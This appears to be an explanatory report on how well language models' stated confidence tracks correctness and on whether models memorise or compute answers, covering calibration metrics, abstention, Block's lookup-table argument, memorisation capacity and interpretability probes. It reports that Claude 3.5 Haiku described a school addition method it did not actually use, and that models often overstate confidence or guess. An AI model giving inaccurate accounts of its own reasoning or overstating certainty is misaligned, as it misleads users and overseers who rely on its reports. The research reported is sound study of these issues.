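Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC used to evaluate methods for detecting training text. If $c^+$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen right answer and $c^-$ the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one, then

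$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. A user can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Another model, also right 90% of the time, might assign 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. Its ECE would be a poor 0.41, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1.

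The second model's problem is easier to fix. A tester who knows how often the model is right at each confidence level can convert its 60% to 100% and its 50% to zero. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) chose this constant using 1,000 separate questions. No correction of this kind can help the first model, because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

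### The same answer in a different prompt

Studies disagree about whether token probability or verbal confidence is the better signal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the result can depend on what text precedes the answer when the tester measures its token probability. They had five open models answer short questions from four datasets and state a probability for each answer. Then they measured the token probabilities of those same answers in different prompts.

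| Signal for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Verbal confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability in one prompt and a lower one in the other. Token probability has almost the same ECE in both prompts, but the errors are in opposite directions. The average token score was 0.149 after the question alone, usually well below the models' accuracy, and 0.732 in the original prompt, where it was always too high.

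Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short answer. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a plain question with a full sentence, which makes a bare name improbable even when it is correct. Kim and Kang recommend measuring an answer's token probability under the prompt that produced it when deciding whether to trust the answer. Most of their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and none wrote out reasoning before answering, though the effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

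A model's measured confidence also depends on how confidence is defined. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 6%, the other valid letters 4% together, and words such as "The" the remaining 90%. Its confidence in B is 6% if all possible outputs count, and 60% if only valid letters do. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that switching between these definitions changed the expected calibration error of small models by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

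### Standing by an answer

In the preprint *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (June 2026) tested whether a model's verbal confidence measures its chance of being right or its readiness to stand by its answer. In the first phase, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence, with no hint of what would follow. In the second phase, it saw its answer again and either committed to it or abstained. An imaginary user would receive the answer if the model committed and "I don't know" if it abstained.

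Four models without reasoning took the test on two multiple-choice sets, SimpleQA (factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder relative of MMLU). Token probability, after temperature scaling, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Verbal confidence managed only 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose labels and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave numbers. Kumaran then compared how well each signal predicted abstention and correctness:

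$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

This gap was positive for the verbal labels in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. The median gap for token probability was only about 0.02.

Verbal confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model answered whenever its estimate exceeded 50%, the estimate would predict the decision perfectly but would predict correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allowed. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence explained by token probability. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness at about chance level (median AUROC 0.49).

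Kumaran interprets the remaining part of verbal confidence as a separate signal of readiness to commit. But the same pattern could arise if the model persistently overestimates how reliable an answer is, since that one error could both raise its stated confidence and make it commit. Either way, users could learn almost nothing from this part of verbal confidence about whether the answer was right.

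Token probability loses its advantage in reasoning models. Kumaran could compare it with verbal confidence in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and verbal confidence was better at separating right from wrong answers in four. A reasoning model has often already named its answer in its chain of thought, so the final letter is almost certain even if the reasoning before it was long and uncertain. Verbal confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations.

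An earlier paper with the same lead author, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, seems to give a more favourable picture. It found that models form the basis of their stated confidence just after answering, before anyone asks for it. In Gemma 3 27B, six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. They should predict it closely if it simply reflected how fluently the answer came out. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation than this, one of how well the answer fits the question.

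Both papers conclude that verbal confidence reflects more than token probability, and that the model computes much of it before being asked for it. They differ on what else it reflects. The 10% figure is consistent with real self-evaluation, but also with biases and fixed habits, and the later results suggest that much of what token probability leaves unexplained doesn't track correctness. A richer evaluation also isn't necessarily more accurate. Even in the ICML paper, average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than Gemma's verbal confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

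### Hard questions and easy ones

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested the verbal confidence of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the results differed greatly between hard and easy questions.

The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a question set that researchers designed to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. For the 1-year range, the models reported 34.2% confidence when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they reported 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

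The models therefore moved their confidence in the right direction, but not far enough. The actual probability rose by 82 points, while the stated probability rose by 46. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect. It doesn't require a motive such as vanity, because confidence that responds only partly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

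| Models on LifeEval | Average stated confidence | Average actual probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
| Six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (one of the six) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 |

Stated confidence and actual probability had an average correlation of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 1 means it states the same confidence however hard the question is. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996.

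The researchers departed from their plan by changing how they scored LifeEval, discarding 54 hedged replies such as "maybe", and keeping only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This left 86 of the 230 logic questions from a law school admission test. These choices could have affected the averages but are unlikely to explain a 25-point error on the 1-year questions. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

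Small models can be much worse calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly, and their average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. On easier benchmarks, verbal confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probability. Under one phrasing of the prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable number on three of the five benchmarks, so dropping unreadable replies would have left a very selective sample.

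Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares models' accuracy with estimates of success derived from their ratings of confidence, ability and effort. On the standard tasks, confidence was too high on average for 11 of 12 models, and the estimate from effort was closer to accuracy for 10 of the 12. This doesn't show that effort is better at picking out wrong answers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

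### Changing the evidence

If a model's confidence reflects its evidence, it should rise when the evidence improves and fall when the evidence gets worse. Kim and Kang tested this by replacing the model's answer with one they supplied and asking only for the probability that it was correct. For each question, they supplied the right answer and a plausible wrong answer that another model had given.

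When the models rated a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the right answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average. It scored higher than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The models' verbal confidence in their own answers had an AUROC of 0.70, but that figure compares answers to different questions, so a model could reach it partly by identifying which questions are easy, which doesn't help when the question stays the same.

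The models assigned an average confidence of only 0.18 to nonsensical answers taken from unrelated questions. But their stated confidence also varied with differences in wording that should not matter. On a set of trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114. The standard form was usually also the one the model would have produced itself, so familiarity may explain the increase.

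Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, took questions that two small models had answered wrongly and replaced each wrong answer with the true one. Confidence rose on some questions, hardly changed on others and fell sharply on the rest. We would expect a fall if the model treated its original answer as correct and the true one as a mistake. In that case its confidence is consistent with the answer it treats as correct, and the fault is that this answer is wrong.

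Models can also respond badly to evidence that they collect themselves. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task and, on multi-step tasks, to update the prediction as they worked. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, even though their progress should have helped them judge. Reasoning models did no better than other models and sometimes did worse, so their good calibration on LifeEval does not carry over to every kind of task.

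A debate confronts a model with opposing evidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%. If both ratings are 75%, their sum is 50 points too high, however difficult the topic is. The sums tended to exceed 100%, which means the two sides were overconfident when taken together.

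Irrelevant information should not change a model's answer or its confidence. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam with and without red herrings in the questions. The red herrings lowered accuracy most on problems that the model had rated as easy without them, although models also have less accuracy to lose on problems they find hard. The models recognised the very hardest problems, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded.

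Testers could also remove evidence, such as the passages that come with BioASQ's biomedical questions, and compare a model's stated confidence with and without it. If that confidence reflects how much the model depends on the text, removing the passage should leave it high on questions the model can answer from memory and lower it on the others.

### Memorised problems and inflated confidence

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that models overestimate their abilities because they mistake memorised solutions for skill. They asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident of solving. Each model wrote 34 per field. They then made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15%. Finally,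 they asked the model to solve each version or declare it infeasible.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each labelled 79% of the altered problems infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' original confidence was based on memory.

The experiment does not establish this. It never measured whether the models had memorised the original problems, which they had written on request. The alterations could also have made some problems invalid. For example, three angles that add up to 180 degrees will usually stop doing so after each is changed by 15%. The researchers checked only 10% of the samples by hand while developing the procedure. Moreover, a model that declines an unfamiliar version is showing less confidence, whereas a model with an inflated view of its own ability would accept the altered problem and then get it wrong. The paper's two measures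 cannot detect this, because they record only whether the model's judgement changed.

The altered riddles offer a better test of the idea. Fascendini and colleagues measured how closely each model could recite each riddle. If the models also stated their confidence, a tester could check whether they were most confident and least accurate on altered versions of the riddles they recited best. That pattern would link memorisation directly to misplaced confidence.

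### When a model repeats its mistake

Disagreement among a model's answers to the same question is a good warning sign that it is making them up. If a model has no information about an obscure person's birthday, it will probably give several different dates. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which agreement among answers was a better signal than the confidence models expressed in words.

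Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero, as it is when the model is always right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore presented it as a way to detect arbitrary wrong answers, not learned errors. Learned errors include common misconceptions and the memorised answer to a riddle when the riddle has been altered, so agreement among a model's answers tends to be least reliable as a sign of correctness where recall misleads the model most.

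Rewording the question between attempts helps only if the error depends on particular words. A sensitivity test can expose a stored answer even when the model repeats it every time.

### Guessing and abstaining

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions with four options. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second scores 70 and the first 60, even though only the second gave any wrong answers, 30 in total. Developers who choose between models by such scores will prefer the second.

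Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains on average by answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > t$$

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The honest model would still score 60, but the guesser would fall to −20. The rule is also useful for testing, because a model needs a usable estimate of $p$ to score well.

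Models can, to some extent, use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues first had models answer 1,000 questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. The models behaved roughly as if they compared their confidence with a threshold and abstained below it. Gemma 3 abstained less often when the researchers artificially raised its internal confidence signals, and more often when they lowered them. When the researchers later told the models which threshold to use, the models adjusted their behaviour accordingly.

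An "I don't know" therefore depends on the model's confidence and on how much confidence it needs to answer, its threshold. In Kumaran's later experiment, the four models without reasoning had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, between 54% and 65%, but abstained on 9% to 72% of the questions. A difference that large is hard to attribute to knowledge alone. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but on some question sets the difference was under 3 percentage points. A model that never abstains may have a low threshold. Similarly, a model that invents an answer to an impossible question may do so because it has learned to be helpful.

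### Training models to report their uncertainty

Some of the overconfidence may come from training. Michael and colleagues point out that if people prefer assured answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback may teach a model to sound more certain than it should. Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training.

An early example is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. It became well calibrated on problems like those in training and remained moderately so on some different kinds. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models. After each answer, the model states a confidence $q$ and receives the reward

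$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared difference is called the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of success. Its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This increases with $p$, so the model can't gain by giving a deliberately bad answer and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues found that the method substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data.

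A lower expected calibration error (ECE) does not always mean more informative confidence. Zhao and colleagues reduced overconfidence without further training by altering a few internal components while the model stated its confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B on questions about little-known facts, one version of the intervention cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with an average Brier score of 0.161. A milder version had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. For comparison, a model that was right 20% of the time and always reported 20% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The stronger intervention may therefore have worked largely by lowering the model's stated confidence on almost every answer. That is an improvement for a model that is usually wrong, but it does not help a user find the right answers.

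Corrections may also fail with a new prompt. Kim and Kang found that a formula that calibrated token probabilities for one prompt did not work for another. Anyone who wants an assistant to abstain below a certain confidence needs to set the threshold using the prompt and the kind of question the assistant will receive in use.

### Explanations and readers' trust

Most users never see token probabilities, and they judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues gave participants answers from language models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

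A fluent model can write a long explanation without having any evidence for it, though readers may take the length as a sign of more evidence. The riddle answer "sugar cube", for example, came with a line-by-line justification. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's judgements did. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to express doubt where the token probability was low, readers' confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and readers got better at recognising wrong answers.

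## What correct answers leave open and what internal evidence adds

Changing a question exposes a stored answer only if the model has not also stored the answer to the changed version. In principle, a machine could store the answers to every version of the train question and get them all right without subtracting one time from another.

### A table of stored replies

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked an improved version of the idea behind it, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a judge might type. One lucky conversation would not show such a capacity. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

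1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could converse by searching the list. When the judge types sentence A, it picks a listed conversation that starts with A and prints the second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it picks one that starts with A, B and C and prints the fourth.
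4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.
5. The machine has no intelligence.
6. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

The claim that the machine has no intelligence is the most open to dispute. Block supports it with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of his play belongs to the grandmasters. Likewise, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block accepts, though, that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and that Martians could be too, even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

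*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) disputes Block's verdict on the machine. It rules out sentient makers who act out every reply, so the replies must come from another source, such as a computer model of a person. The table is then an optimised version of that model, and anyone who would credit the model with mental states can't deny them to the table without further argument. A defender of Block could answer that the model worked out every reply before the conversation began, much as the grandmasters did the chess player's thinking for him.

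### The reply from size

Block roughly estimated the table's size. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He also describes a more compact version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, it still has $10^{750}$ branches. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

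Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, answered Searle's Chinese room argument in 2009 by considering how big the book would have to be. He imagined a man who can't add but follows a book to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book listing every answer would need $10^{200}$ entries. Any book that fits in a room must therefore contain a method, and someone who learned it by heart would have learned to add.

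In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) sets out the general form of this reply. A giant table needs no concepts, but nobody could explain how a compact program holds the same conversations without supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a program's size decides whether it has a mind. He argues only that, because a finite table could cover every conversation of realistic length, anyone who claims that no computer could pass the Turing test has to argue that passing would take too much time or memory.

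Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass is statistical proof that the machine is not a lookup table. He estimated that even a table the size of the universe would run out of replies in under a minute of conversation.

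A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 200 words a minute, five letters a word and one bit a letter, English carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations after $t$ seconds is about $2^{17t}$. A store 14 billion light years across, with one bit in every Planck volume (the smallest volume usually thought to have physical meaning), would hold about $10^{182}$ bits, or $2^{605}$, and would be full after about 36 seconds of conversation. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber reports that a later calculation, which also accounts for the time needed to communicate across space, reduced the limit to a few seconds.

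Block had two answers to objections of this kind. First, his target was a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. Second, a definition that excludes huge tables places a condition on what happens inside the machine, which concedes his main point. The second answer is right, but the condition is mild. A tester can show that a real language model is not using a table by combining its answers with an upper limit on how much it can store, without settling the definition of intelligence.

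### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that limit. They count a model as having memorised a text to the extent that the model makes the text easier to compress than a reference model does. In terms of probabilities, the number of memorised bits is

$$m(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{P_{\text{model}}(x),\; P_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

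If the reference model assigns a text a probability of $2^{-40}$ and the trained model assigns it $2^{-5}$, the trained model has memorised 35 bits. This definition helps separate memorisation from calculation, which tests that ask a model to continue a passage can fail to do. For example, a model that correctly gives $2^{100}$ as 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have stored the number or worked it out. If a reference model that can do arithmetic also gives the answer a high probability, the answer adds little to the number of memorised bits.

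To find how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no rule to learn, and increased the number of strings until the models stopped storing more. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at half precision and 3.83 at full precision. The paper's overall estimate is about 3.6.

The definition works less well for ordinary text, where the reference is a larger model whose training data included all of the smaller model's data. If both models have memorised where Lincoln was born, the fact counts as general knowledge, although in this report's terms it is recall.

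The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also uncertain. The largest model in the table of random-string results had 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with a trillion extrapolates it by a factor of about 146,000. Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on its own family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained from invented facts.

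At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The table compares this with the sizes of some complete answer tables. The last row, from *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), covers 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Complete table | Entries | Bits needed | Fits in $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ bits? |
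|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | $10^4$ | $8 \times 10^4$ | Yes |
| Products of two five-digit numbers | $8.1 \times 10^9$ | $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ | Yes |
| Products of two six-digit numbers | $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ | No |
| Products of two ten-digit numbers | $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{21}$ | No |
| Replies in 100-word conversations | $10^{400}$ | $10^{403}$ | No |

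There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, so there are $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ ordered pairs. A product of up to 20 digits takes about 66 bits. A table that stored each pair in only one order would need $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ bits, about 750 million times what the model could hold. If the model stored nothing but products, it would have the answer to about one random pair in 750 million. A few correct answers to random pairs, with no calculator or code available, would therefore rule out a plain table.

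This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact capacity. Even if each 16-bit parameter held a full 16 bits, the table would be about 170 million times too large. The argument fails for five-digit numbers, because the complete table would take up less than a tenth of the estimated capacity. A tester would then need other evidence, such as the contents of the training data, that the model had not been trained on the products.

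A model's capacity also limits how much of its training text it can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. It can still memorise texts that occur many times, but not most of its training text. This fits the poor results of membership tests on ordinary web text. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, then increasingly learned reusable patterns.

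### Patchworks of partial rules

A model that multiplies ten-digit numbers correctly without a lookup table might still lack a single general method. Block himself suggested a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a set of conversational tricks. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. The argument from size does not rule out such a machine.

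A model could multiply using only partial rules. It could look up the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, using a table of only 100 entries. Looking up the last three digits would take a million entries, or about 10 million bits. It could get the first few digits by rounding both numbers. A model with only these rules would get the beginning and end of most products right but the middle wrong, because the middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers. Scoring each digit separately would reveal this pattern.

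Other patchworks are harder to detect. A model might use different rules for different kinds of number that together cover 95% of random pairs. It would score the same as a model with one general method and a 5% rate of slips. As with the haiku, the pattern of errors should help to tell the two apart, because repeated errors on certain kinds of number would point to gaps between rules rather than slips.

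Choi proposes a way to tell memorising from knowing. If $N$ is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and $C$ is the length of its complete description in bits, its intelligence density is

$$I = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}$$

By one definition, a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers, as a multiplication table does. It knows a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of answers grows without limit, as with a short program for multiplication. Oddly, a circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed length without error does not know addition under this definition, because adding longer numbers would take a larger circuit. Since nobody can test a model on infinitely long numbers, a tester can only lengthen the numbers and check whether accuracy falls faster than the extra steps would explain.

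Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers whether models might work by approximate retrieval, which matches a new input to similar stored ones. For example, a translator might compare words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. If "kitty" is new to it, it could still give the answer stored for "kitten", *chaton*, because the two words share the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt*. Yetman replies that comparing inputs by stored features is already a way of using representations. But "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *en*), so the same translator would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*. A correct answer on a new case therefore shows that the model generalises, but not that it uses the relevant features to do so.

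Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Its suggested moves were legal 99.99% of the time. After the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play, it still suggested legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games that included those lines. A table of past games could not do this. The model might be keeping track of the board, or it might have a large collection of rules about which moves tend to follow others.

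### Reading a property from the activations

To find out, researchers can examine the model's activations, the list of numbers that each layer produces for each token. They record the activations for many inputs and train a probe to predict some property from them, such as whether a square on the Othello board is occupied. A simple probe calculates

$$P(\text{property present}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

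where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on inputs it has not seen.

A probe that successfully predicts a property may be computing it from other information in the model's activations. Suppose the activations contain a train's departure and arrival times but not the duration of the journey. A probe powerful enough to subtract could still learn to output the duration, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model had calculated it.

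In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a complex probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 93%, while a simple one scores 95% and 60%. The simple probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 35 points instead of 4, so its success is much better evidence of what the model encodes.

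Very simple probes largely avoid this problem. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre, Ellie Pavlick and colleagues studied how models represent possible and impossible events, such as cooling a drink with snow, which is unusual but possible, and cooling it with fire, which is impossible. Token probability doesn't reliably separate the two, because a sentence about an impossible event may use common words in a common order. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activations for two kinds of sentence and used it to classify other sentences. This worked more reliably than earlier studies of models' judgements had suggested, and it also helped predict how people classified individual sentences.

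The evidence is less favourable on whether models represent who does what to whom. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" contain the same words but describe different events. In *Do Large Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (2025), Joseph Denning and colleagues compared models' activations for sentences with the same or reversed roles. Unlike people's judgements of similarity, the overall similarity of the activations reflected sentence structure more than roles. The researchers found little information about roles in the layers' activations, but some attention heads, which pass information between tokens, distinguished the roles reliably.

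Overall similarity can hide small differences that a model could still use. If information about roles accounts for 1% of the squared length of a list of activations, and reversing the roles reverses that part, the two lists will still have a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A model could answer correctly using that 1%. The result therefore suggests that roles influence a model's representations less than they influence people's judgements, but it does not suggest that the models confuse the nurse with the pilot.

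### Changing the activations

Even when information is present, a model may not use it. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printer's as well as about the streets, though someone finding their way uses only the information about the streets. Yetman therefore sets four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must make reliable behaviour possible, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. A probe can establish only the first condition, and testing the others usually takes an intervention.

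Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations as if a disc on the board had changed colour, and the moves it suggested changed to fit the altered board. This should not have happened if the probe had merely picked up information the model didn't use.

The train question illustrates how an intervention can distinguish recalling a detail from calculating an answer. A researcher runs the model on the original question, about a train from 14:10 to 16:45, and on a second question, about a train from 09:00 to 10:55 (a journey of 1 hour 55 minutes). The researcher then copies selected activations at one layer from the second run into the first. If the model now answers "1 hour 55 minutes" to the first question, the copied activations probably carry the length of the journey, because combining either of the second train's times with one of the first train's would give a different answer. Repeating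 this at other layers would show where the model works out the length.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers found a feature, a pattern in the model's activations, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it was specific to that bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge and even described itself as the bridge.

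The result shows that the feature can affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally answers questions about the bridge, because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. Smaller changes within that range would be more informative, as would a comparison with equally large changes to unrelated features. Switching a feature off can also mislead, because a model that normally relies on the feature may have a second way to reach the same answer.

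### A correct answer and a correct explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined two calculations rather than using the method taught in schools. One set of features estimated the sum, while another computed that its last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

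When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method is correct, but the model did not use it. The model probably learned the explanation from texts that teach arithmetic, and separately learned to add by predicting the results of sums.

Comparing the explanation with the answer would not have revealed the difference, because both were correct. This comparison can show that a model describes a concept and then misuses it, but not that a correct description helped produce a correct answer. The answers could not have ruled out a lookup table either, because all the sums of two numbers up to 99 would take up only about 80,000 bits. Only internal evidence could show that the model used partial rules that work together. People also misreport how they reach their answers, so the model's false account of its method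 does not by itself show that it failed to understand addition.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding, which they link to different kinds of internal organisation:

| Level | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Links between features that record facts, which the model updates as things change | A link between Michael Jordan and basketball |
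| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces many separate facts | A general method for addition |

The clearest evidence for the third level comes from grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and then, much later and often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this change usually makes the model simpler inside, as we would expect if it replaced many stored answers with one method.

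Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out such a method in 2023. They had trained a small network on clock arithmetic with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 112 plus 3 gives 2. The network learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

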